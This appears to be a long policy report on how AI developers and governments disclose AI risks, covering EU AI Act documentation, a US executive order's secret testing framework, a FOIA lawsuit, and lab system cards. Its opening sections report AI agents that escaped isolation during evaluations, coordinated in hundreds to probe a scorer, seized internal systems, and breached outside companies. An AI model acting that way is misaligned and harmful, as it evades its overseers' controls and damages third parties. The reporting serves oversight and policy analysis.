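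OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal the test answers. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. It also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. People designing safeguards need to know about this cooperation, because a defence built to contain one agent may fail against hundreds working together. A short and plain statement in a state agency's files would probably have left it out.

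The reasons for secrecy mostly concern particular details, such as an unrepaired flaw or a victim's name. They justify delaying or removing those details, but they are poor reasons to hide the incident itself. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggested that official reports start with a simple notice when a full report would interfere with the response, with the rest following once the danger has passed.

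### What outsiders still don't know

OpenAI's technical report answered many questions experts had asked in July. Agents had gained unauthorised internet access by May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym test took over an internal system. An alarm the next day led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop it. The agents kept using the system until they overloaded it on July 4. OpenAI shut the system down the next day, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, one day before agents got out again. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

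Several matters remain open:

- Who at OpenAI knew about the warnings, and whether they acted reasonably. OpenAI's report says that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine the company's safeguards, its security failures or the quality of its response.
- How complete the record is. METR's data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and there was so much of it that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it.
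- Whether OpenAI's own account is correct throughout. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's side. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it.
- How often this happens elsewhere. Companies that have announced nothing may have had no such incidents, or may have kept them quiet.

### More incidents, and proposals to close the gap

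Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed unauthorised access by its own agents. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack, which could reveal more facts than the reporting law did.

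In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the proposed reporting trigger as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would plainly have covered the Hugging Face breach, without any argument about deception or catastrophe. It is still narrower than Arnold and Llerena's approach, which would require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or failures of safety and security, even if no outsider is harmed. Under OpenAI's wording, a developer might not have to report agents that took over only its own systems.

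*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that American companies have no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. A bill in Congress would make AI companies report attempts by their models to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, with a proposal to let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence of precautions. Neither had become law as of mid-September.

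The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, has gone further by sending OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

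Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had so far only sent the requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of annual sales for breaking the EU's AI Act.

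The Act exempts research, however, and both companies' incidents happened during testing, so legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can act at all. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's purpose favors the Commission, since the agents harmed outside companies whether or not OpenAI and Anthropic called the work research. If the exemption applies anyway, European regulators, much like California's, will have little power over a dangerous model until its developer releases it.

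## Full reports for the regulator, summaries for the public: the European Union

The European Union's rules give its regulator much more information than the three American states' rules give theirs. The AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in every member state, comes with a voluntary code on how to comply. The code creates a form of tiered disclosure, in which developers that follow it send the European Commission's AI Office an almost unredacted account of a frontier model's risks, while the public gets a summary.

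### One model, three sets of documents

A company that releases a new language model in Europe must prepare documents for three kinds of reader under the European Commission's *Article 53*, an official text that includes the amendments of July 2026. Regulators can request the most detailed set, the technical documentation, which covers how the company trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations. The company doesn't have to send this until the AI Office asks. National authorities that need it request it through the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

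Companies that build products on the model get a smaller set of documents. These must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own duties under the Act. A firm making a tool that summarises patients' records, for example, needs to know how often the model gets facts wrong. The developer may protect its trade secrets, so the firm won't necessarily learn how the model works inside.

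The public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, which follows a template from the AI Office. Under the template issued in July 2025, developers name large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, but disclose much less about data they licensed privately. The summary can help authors find out whether a company used their work, but readers can learn very little from it about whether the model is dangerous.

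Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. This risk covers significant effects on matters such as public health or security that stem from the most advanced models' abilities and can spread at scale, according to the copy of *Article 55* published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Developers of these models, broadly the frontier models, must test them and assess and reduce the risks. But neither article requires developers to publish their risk assessments, a commitment that appears only in the voluntary code.

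### What the AI Office receives

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and calls for two main documents from developers.

One document is a safety framework covering the company's models in general. It must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when the company's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The AI Office gets "(unredacted) access" to the framework within five business days of the company approving it.

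The other is the Model Report, which covers a particular model. The developer must justify why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and list conditions that would undermine that view. It must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, how it protects the model weights from theft, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The report includes any available reports from independent evaluators or, if the developer used none, explains why it didn't have to. The developer must also tell the AI Office about developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read, or a method that makes it easier to spread training over many sites.

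The main argument against publishing such a report in full is that parts of it would be very useful to a thief or a competitor. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those "required by national security laws" that bind the developer. An American company might therefore have to withhold test results that the US government had classified.

The developer must provide the report by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest if it believes the developer is acting in good faith. The interim version must contain the justification for accepting the risks. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines that justification, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

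A developer could still write a vague report, but the Code lets the AI Office request the missing details. The developer must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and must supply them on request.

The Code also requires more after an incident than California's law, which requires only a short statement. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, whether or not anyone was hurt, and two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer must later add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed.

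### When the public gets a summary

The Code's rule on publication is much weaker. Developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company could read this narrowly and decide that informing the AI Office is enough. It could also reason that outsiders regularly find errors that insiders miss, so publication nearly always helps assess risk. The Code tells developers to interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which favours the broader reading. However, the company first decides whether publication is necessary, and the Code doesn't require it to tell the public why it published nothing.

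A model is also exempt if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer therefore doesn't have to write a new summary for every small update, but the public has to trust the developer's comparison of the two models.

When a developer publishes a summary of its Model Report, the summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards. The developer may remove material "to not undermine the effectiveness" of its safeguards or "to protect sensitive commercial information". The Code doesn't define "sensitive commercial information", which could well cover more than trade secrets. Unlike the state redaction clauses, the Code doesn't require developers to mark what they removed or give reasons.

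| Document | Who reads it | What the developer may remove | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | No removals specified | Act |
| Documentation for product builders | Companies that plan to use the model | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Act |
| Summary of training content | Public | Detail the template doesn't ask for | Act |
| Safety framework | AI Office | Nothing | Code |
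| Model Report | AI Office | Only what national security law requires | Code |
| Summaries of the framework and Model Report | Public, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Code |

The EU therefore lets its regulator see far more than California does, but it may entitle the public to less. In practice the two systems complement each other, because the largest developers are subject to both and anyone in Europe can read what California requires those developers to publish on their websites.

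### Who signed, and what they have published

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed all three chapters. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" with the Act, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Since the Act itself doesn't require public summaries of risk assessments, such a company may be able to comply without publishing any.

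Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as its own text states. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes, partly because they have "limited legal effect". The Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

OpenAI's public summary of its European framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, leaves out the test scores that would signal a more dangerous model, and readers can't tell whether the AI Office's version includes them.

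In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's measures. The Anthropic and OpenAI documents were older than the Code. Meta had published a framework without signing the Code, so a company's signature was a poor guide to whether the public could read its framework.

Following individual models is harder still. Companies commonly publish system cards, but the Code doesn't require them to say whether a card is also the summary of a Model Report. It sets no template, minimum length or deadline for the summaries, and suggests only that companies might put them on their own websites. An outsider who finds no summary can't easily tell whether the developer broke its commitment, relied on the exemption for similar models, or decided that publication was unnecessary.

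### Confidentiality, and sharing with other countries

An archive of unredacted reports on the world's most capable models would be an obvious target for spies. Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, is meant to limit this risk. Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations and public and national security. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it.

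The deletion rule reduces what a thief could steal, but it could also deprive the AI Office of evidence. An old Model Report may be the best proof that a developer's confident predictions were wrong. Developers must keep their own records for ten years, which helps if officials remember what to ask for.

Article 78 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if they already have an arrangement with that country that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality". This is broader than California's law, which doesn't list foreign governments among the recipients of incident reports. But the provision covers only "regulatory authorities", so a government institute that tests models without regulating them, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, might not qualify. Article 78 also leaves intact authorities' rights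 and duties to issue warnings.

### What the AI Office must be able to do

The public can't check a developer's most important claim, that the remaining risks are acceptable. Independent researchers can't repeat a test from a high-level description of its result, and other developers can't copy a safeguard they haven't read about. Finding mistakes falls mainly to the AI Office and any outside evaluators the developer has given access.

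So the AI Office first needs to be able to test models, because a Model Report is the developer's own account and can mislead even when it is complete and unredacted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026. With access, officials can run a model themselves and check, for example, whether it refuses to help with a biological weapon. For models on the market before the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement starts only in 2027 (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)).

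The July amendments gave the AI Office further powers over many products that a developer builds on its own model, such as chatbots. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to explain its system, and appoint independent experts to help. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. However, officials can enter premises only within the EU, and most frontier developers do their main work in the United States.

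The AI Office also needs to read reports promptly, because it doesn't approve models before release. It may receive the full report three weeks after millions of people have started using the model, and the next model may follow within months. The office can't act on the risks disclosed in a report until someone there has read it.

That takes skilled staff. The amended Act promises the AI Office "adequate resources", and its preamble calls for enough permanent employees with technical expertise. Both leave the amount to the ordinary budget process, so neither guarantees any posts.

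The public also needs a way to judge whether the AI Office is doing its job. The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the 2026 breaches suggest that it doesn't simply accept what companies volunteer, but outsiders learned of those requests largely through the press. The AI Office could report each year how many Model Reports it received, how many it challenged and how many models it tested. Publishing those numbers wouldn't help an attacker, and it would let the public see if the office had challenged no reports or tested no models.

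### Police and border systems outside public view

The Act's clearest exception to public transparency concerns government users of AI. Besides models, the Act regulates high-risk AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as schools, hiring and policing. Developers must register most of these systems in an EU database before selling them or putting them into service, and public authorities must register their use of them. The database is meant to be searchable by the public.

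The European Commission's *Article 49* makes an exception for AI systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. These go into "a secure non-public section", which only the Commission and certain national supervisors may see.

That section also contains less information. *Annex II*, a list of the database's fields compiled by the civil liberties group Statewatch, shows that entries for police and migration systems don't describe the data a system uses or how it reaches its results. They also omit summaries of the authorities' assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. The regulator therefore gets a shorter entry and the public gets none, whereas for frontier models the public gets a summary of what the regulator sees in full.

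Supervisors can obtain more information on request. When a police, immigration or asylum authority develops its own high-risk system, Article 78 lets it keep the technical documentation on its premises, but it must give the supervisor immediate access or a copy if asked. Only the supervisor's officials with the right security clearance may read it.

In Verfassungsblog's *Technology Multiplies Secrecy* (2025), the legal scholars Deirdre Curtin and Ludivine Stewart argue that the exception treats any disclosure in these fields as a risk by default. Asylum seekers are badly placed to challenge a system, and the civil society groups that often do so for them can't challenge one they don't know about. Curtin and Stewart would prefer a public register from which authorities could withhold particular information when releasing it would harm a public interest. Caterina Rodelli of the digital rights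 group Access Now called the exemption "a dangerous precedent" in Computer Weekly, warning that governments would use such systems first against racialised people and later against journalists and political opponents.

The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, only partly answers this. It says authorities must still register these systems and that access should be "strictly limited" to the Commission and supervisors, who in effect monitor them on the public's behalf. The best argument for secrecy is that people can evade a system they understand. A smuggler who learned which travel patterns a border system flags could choose another route.

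That is a good reason to hide how a system works, but the restricted entries don't contain this information. They mostly record who supplies a system, what it is for, and who uses it and where. Sometimes even those details could expose a covert operation, but they could be withheld case by case. A blanket exception also hides routine tools when knowing about them would help nobody escape the police.

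Campaigners have had more success with another part of the register. If a developer decides that its system is not high-risk, despite being used in a sensitive area, it must register that decision. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty, and 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals objected in a joint letter (EDRi's *AI Omnibus*). Without the duty, according to epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators*, the public would "have no way of knowing which providers have exempted themselves".

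Legislators kept the duty but shortened the entry. Developers must still state which legal condition they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they offer the system. National authorities can request the full assessment.

The public can't yet look up any of these systems. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission had delayed the database even though the amendments didn't postpone the article that requires registration. Companies may have been required since August 2026 to register in a database that doesn't exist. They could respond that the rules defining high-risk systems were also postponed, to December 2027 for uses such as policing and hiring. Systems that public authorities are already using by then don't have to comply until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly.

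## Classified tests and an unpublished framework: United States Executive Order 14409

In the European Union, the public can read the rules on what developers must report about their models' risks, but not most of the reports. The United States government has kept even its rules secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, called for classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and for a voluntary framework that gives officials access to the strongest models before release. The White House finished the framework by August 1 but has refused to publish it. When a nonprofit sued for a copy, the government replied that every page was exempt from disclosure.

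### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create the tests and the framework.

The tests are a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, and this one assesses "advanced cyber capabilities", which might include finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. Officials must also determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't otherwise define. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not count as one.

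Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes this determination. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director at the White House. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets this as giving the director power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it.

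Under the framework, a developer can then take three steps:

1. It can ask the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply to this access.
3. It can work with the government to choose those trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. A bank or a power company might qualify.

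The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, and the public gets it later still. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access, so the total delay could be much longer than a month.

Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes this as reinforcing the administration's commitment to a voluntary approach. But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part couldn't sue under clause 3(c).

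### What the security reason covers

The order doesn't explain why the benchmark must be classified, but there are good reasons to keep it secret. A realistic hacking test needs realistic targets, so some tasks may involve unpatched flaws or methods that the NSA itself uses. Publishing those tasks would help attackers. It would also make the test unreliable, because a developer could train its model to fail those tasks and so look safer than it was.

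This justifies secret test questions, but the case for a secret threshold is weaker. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is also classified, and the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Keeping the threshold secret could stop a developer from holding a model's score just below it. But the system is voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid review can choose not to submit its model. Developers that want to cooperate need to know early whether the process will delay their release.

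Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests borrowing from export controls on computer chips, which use public measures such as processor speed to show which products need attention. Officials could keep the hacking tests classified and publish a rough screen based on computing power or capability. Developers would then know whether to expect a review without learning what the tests contained.

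It is harder to judge whether test results should be secret. A hostile government could use a list of the tasks a model completed to decide which model to steal and what to use it for. A general finding, such as that a model can break into a typical hospital's network without help, would also interest attackers, but it would give hospitals a reason to improve their defences. Officials don't seem to have drawn this distinction. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the Commerce Department, used to publish reports on its reviews of models. Officials told the center to pause these reports while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

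The security reason hardly applies to the framework's rules, such as who can submit a model, how long the review lasts and how officials choose trusted partners. A foreign hacker would gain little from reading them. A few details could help a thief, such as where the government stores the models it receives, but officials could redact those. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that when the government evaluates drugs, vehicles or construction projects for public safety, it uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually review. The order describes the benchmarking process as "classified", but not the framework.

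### A finished framework that few people have read

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official didn't describe the framework's contents, and told Axios that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day staff went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Three people familiar with the discussions said that the White House had no plans to release it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

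Public knowledge of the contents comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments that log everyone who uses them, and employees would have limited access. Several parts of the administration would share the review.

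Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. That makes the tests more accurate, since a model can change a lot in its last months of development, but the government may never see a model that a company uses only internally. A review tied to release dates would probably have missed the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

Smaller companies and open-source developers were largely absent from these meetings. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that advocacy groups complained that this secrecy entrenches the largest companies, because everyone else has to work without knowing the rules. The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports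 that some observers thought the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

Secrecy could also leave the government with fewer models to test. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported an industry worry that companies that missed the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

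On September 9, a coalition of 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. The letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, has signatories from both left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. But they said it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and warned that sharing the document only with the largest companies could help them shape regulation in their favour. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework while drafting its own rules.

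The letter had no visible effect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the next day that the framework was still unreleased, as did Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on October 13 in the legal publication Lawfare. The White House had not responded when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the document private, and its first detailed reasons came out in a lawsuit.

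### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless an exemption applies. On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. It asked for the framework's full text, the names of the companies taking part, the terms, and the legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House launched in July under another part of the order.

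Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says that the group doesn't want classified information and that the benchmarks and thresholds "are not the subject of these requests". The dispute is therefore almost entirely about the rules, where the security argument is weakest.

The group asked the agencies to hurry because the legal protections that companies rely on when they share information with GOLD EAGLE were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them, and legislators couldn't judge a programme whose terms they hadn't seen. New frontier models were also coming out every few weeks or months, each presumably going through the secret process. And after the Hugging Face breach, independent evaluators were working out how to prevent another one without knowing whether the government already tested for that kind of failure.

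The cyber office answered that limited resources would keep it from replying within the usual 20 days. The science office said the request had to be submitted another way, so the group sent it again. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau missed the ten-day legal deadline for responding to the request for faster handling. Protect Democracy sued all four on September 1 in the federal court in Washington. It asked for the records by September 30, along with a Vaughn index, a list describing each record an agency withholds and the legal reason for withholding it.

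On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the terms that AI companies received for GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described an agreement between them that month. But on October 30 the cyber office, writing for all four agencies, sent a letter and an index but no records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the fullest account of the letter and index, reports that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages, withheld all of them in full, and said no part could reasonably be separated and released.

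| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Either the agencies have no such document or they didn't find it.

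### How well the exemptions fit

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. According to the letter, unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with August 3, when the official spoke of the framework as unclassified.

The official may have been wrong, the framework may contain a classified passage such as the threshold, or the government may have classified the document later. The 2009 executive order on classification lets an agency classify a record even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes responsibility for the decision. If only a passage is sensitive, however, the agencies should be able to release the rest. At least some of the seven pages of procedure are probably safe to publish.

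Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects details of cyber threats and defences that companies share with federal agencies. The Act could cover a company's message about its own customers' security, but it seems less likely to cover a framework that the government wrote.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency gets from outside. The government claims it for the 28 messages, saying that the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists submitted for national security purposes. This claim is more convincing, since rivals would like to know who a developer's most important customers are. A list of partners would also tell attackers which organisations had access to a powerful model that nobody else could use. But neither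 concern would stop the government from publishing the criteria for choosing partners.

Exemption 5 covers privileged communications inside the government. The letter mentions the privileges for communications with the president, deliberations before a decision, and lawyers' advice. The privilege for deliberations normally covers drafts and recommendations, but the framework is a finished document that officials went over with companies. The presidential privilege is broader and can cover final documents, so whether the government can withhold the framework may depend on which privilege it relies on.

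Withholding the draft executive order is a much more ordinary use of Exemption 5, because the draft includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. But the government identified this draft as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If that is the only such record, the public has no official explanation of which law allows either programme.

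Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it had reviewed by November 6. A judge can test the claims by reading the seven pages in private, though judges usually give considerable weight to what agencies say about national security. None of the state laws on safety frameworks explicitly provides for this kind of review of a company's redactions.

### Whether a voluntary review can work like a licence

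The argument that it already does is based mainly on events before the framework was finished. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive under its export-control powers. Protect Democracy says that this led to the suspension of worldwide access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within 90 minutes, and that the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. At first, Mythos 5 returned only for organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners. The bureau lifted all the controls on June 30.

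OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

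*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one does. The government sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets the model early and when the public gets it. A company that saw what happened to Anthropic would think carefully before refusing a request. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, which gave other companies further reason to be cautious.

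The Center for American Progress leans left, but critics on the right agree with much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation is a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. Its post *What Should Be Done* (2026), published while GPT-5.6 was still restricted, called the programme "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which supports free markets, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy.

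The administration's answer is mostly in the order itself, which describes the framework as voluntary, rules out mandatory licensing under section 3 and promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The administration's actions offer some support for this. It removed the controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, and it gave up influence over a large part of the market by leaving open-weight models out of the framework. The June directive also can't have punished Anthropic for refusing to join the framework, because the framework didn't exist yet.

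Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said that companies cooperate to be in the government's "good graces". Companies often cooperate with governments for that reason, even when no licence is involved. The arrangement becomes coercive if companies that don't cooperate can expect to suffer for it.

The October index strengthens the critics' case. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it describes the 28 messages as identifying trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were approving individual customers more than a month before the framework was finished. This is consistent with the joint selection the order describes, if companies proposed the names and the government checked them. But a company that can't give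 a customer its product until an official clears that customer is in much the same position as one that needs a permit.

The best evidence on whether the framework is voluntary would be how the government treated a company that declined to take part. Outsiders can't look for such a case because the government won't say who participates. This is a serious drawback of keeping the rules secret, including for the administration, since publishing the terms might help it rebut the charge that the framework isn't voluntary.

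Many critics accept that the government sometimes needs to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress acknowledged that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, argued that its governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

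Officials could improve the process without waiting for Congress or publishing test questions. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the NSA's standards. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But many of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might be slower to criticise the agency than to criticise a developer.

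The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Outsiders currently can't tell whether a regional hospital group was turned down, or whether the reason was weak security or a lack of contacts in Washington. The Center for American Progress gave a more political example, in which a president lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other. Published criteria would give an excluded organisation a basis for challenging the decision, though they wouldn't prevent favouritism.

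## What laboratories publish about dangerous capabilities and show to outside evaluators

AI companies test their own models for dangerous capabilities and keep many of the details private, as the US government does with its classified tests. They publish results in system cards, and also in risk reports, where they argue that the risks from their models are acceptable. A few outside evaluators see more, usually under agreements that let the company remove passages from what the evaluators publish. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators closer access. In the same months, Anthropic withheld a model from a British government tester, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that partly concerned an outside evaluator.

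### What system cards contain

A developer that reports a capability test can publish the questions, the method, the score, and the threshold at which it would add safeguards. The questions are the most dangerous to publish, because they could help an attacker and because later models may learn the answers from the internet. A threshold is much less useful to an attacker, but without one a reader can't tell whether a score of 60% is reassuring.

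*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in what companies disclosed. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and gave scores with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models and reported whether they had crossed set thresholds, but not how often they refused or how well the safeguards on the public versions worked. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. It reported that the model refused more often than earlier ones but gave no rate.

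Cyber tests had similar problems. Meta said it ran some of its hacking tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests, so readers couldn't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the skill or because it refused the task.

All those models are now several generations old, but companies still withhold basic figures, such as the preset test scores missing from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. The first is a good reason to withhold biological test questions, but neither is a strong reason to withhold a threshold, which would be of little use to a rival and even less use to a terrorist.

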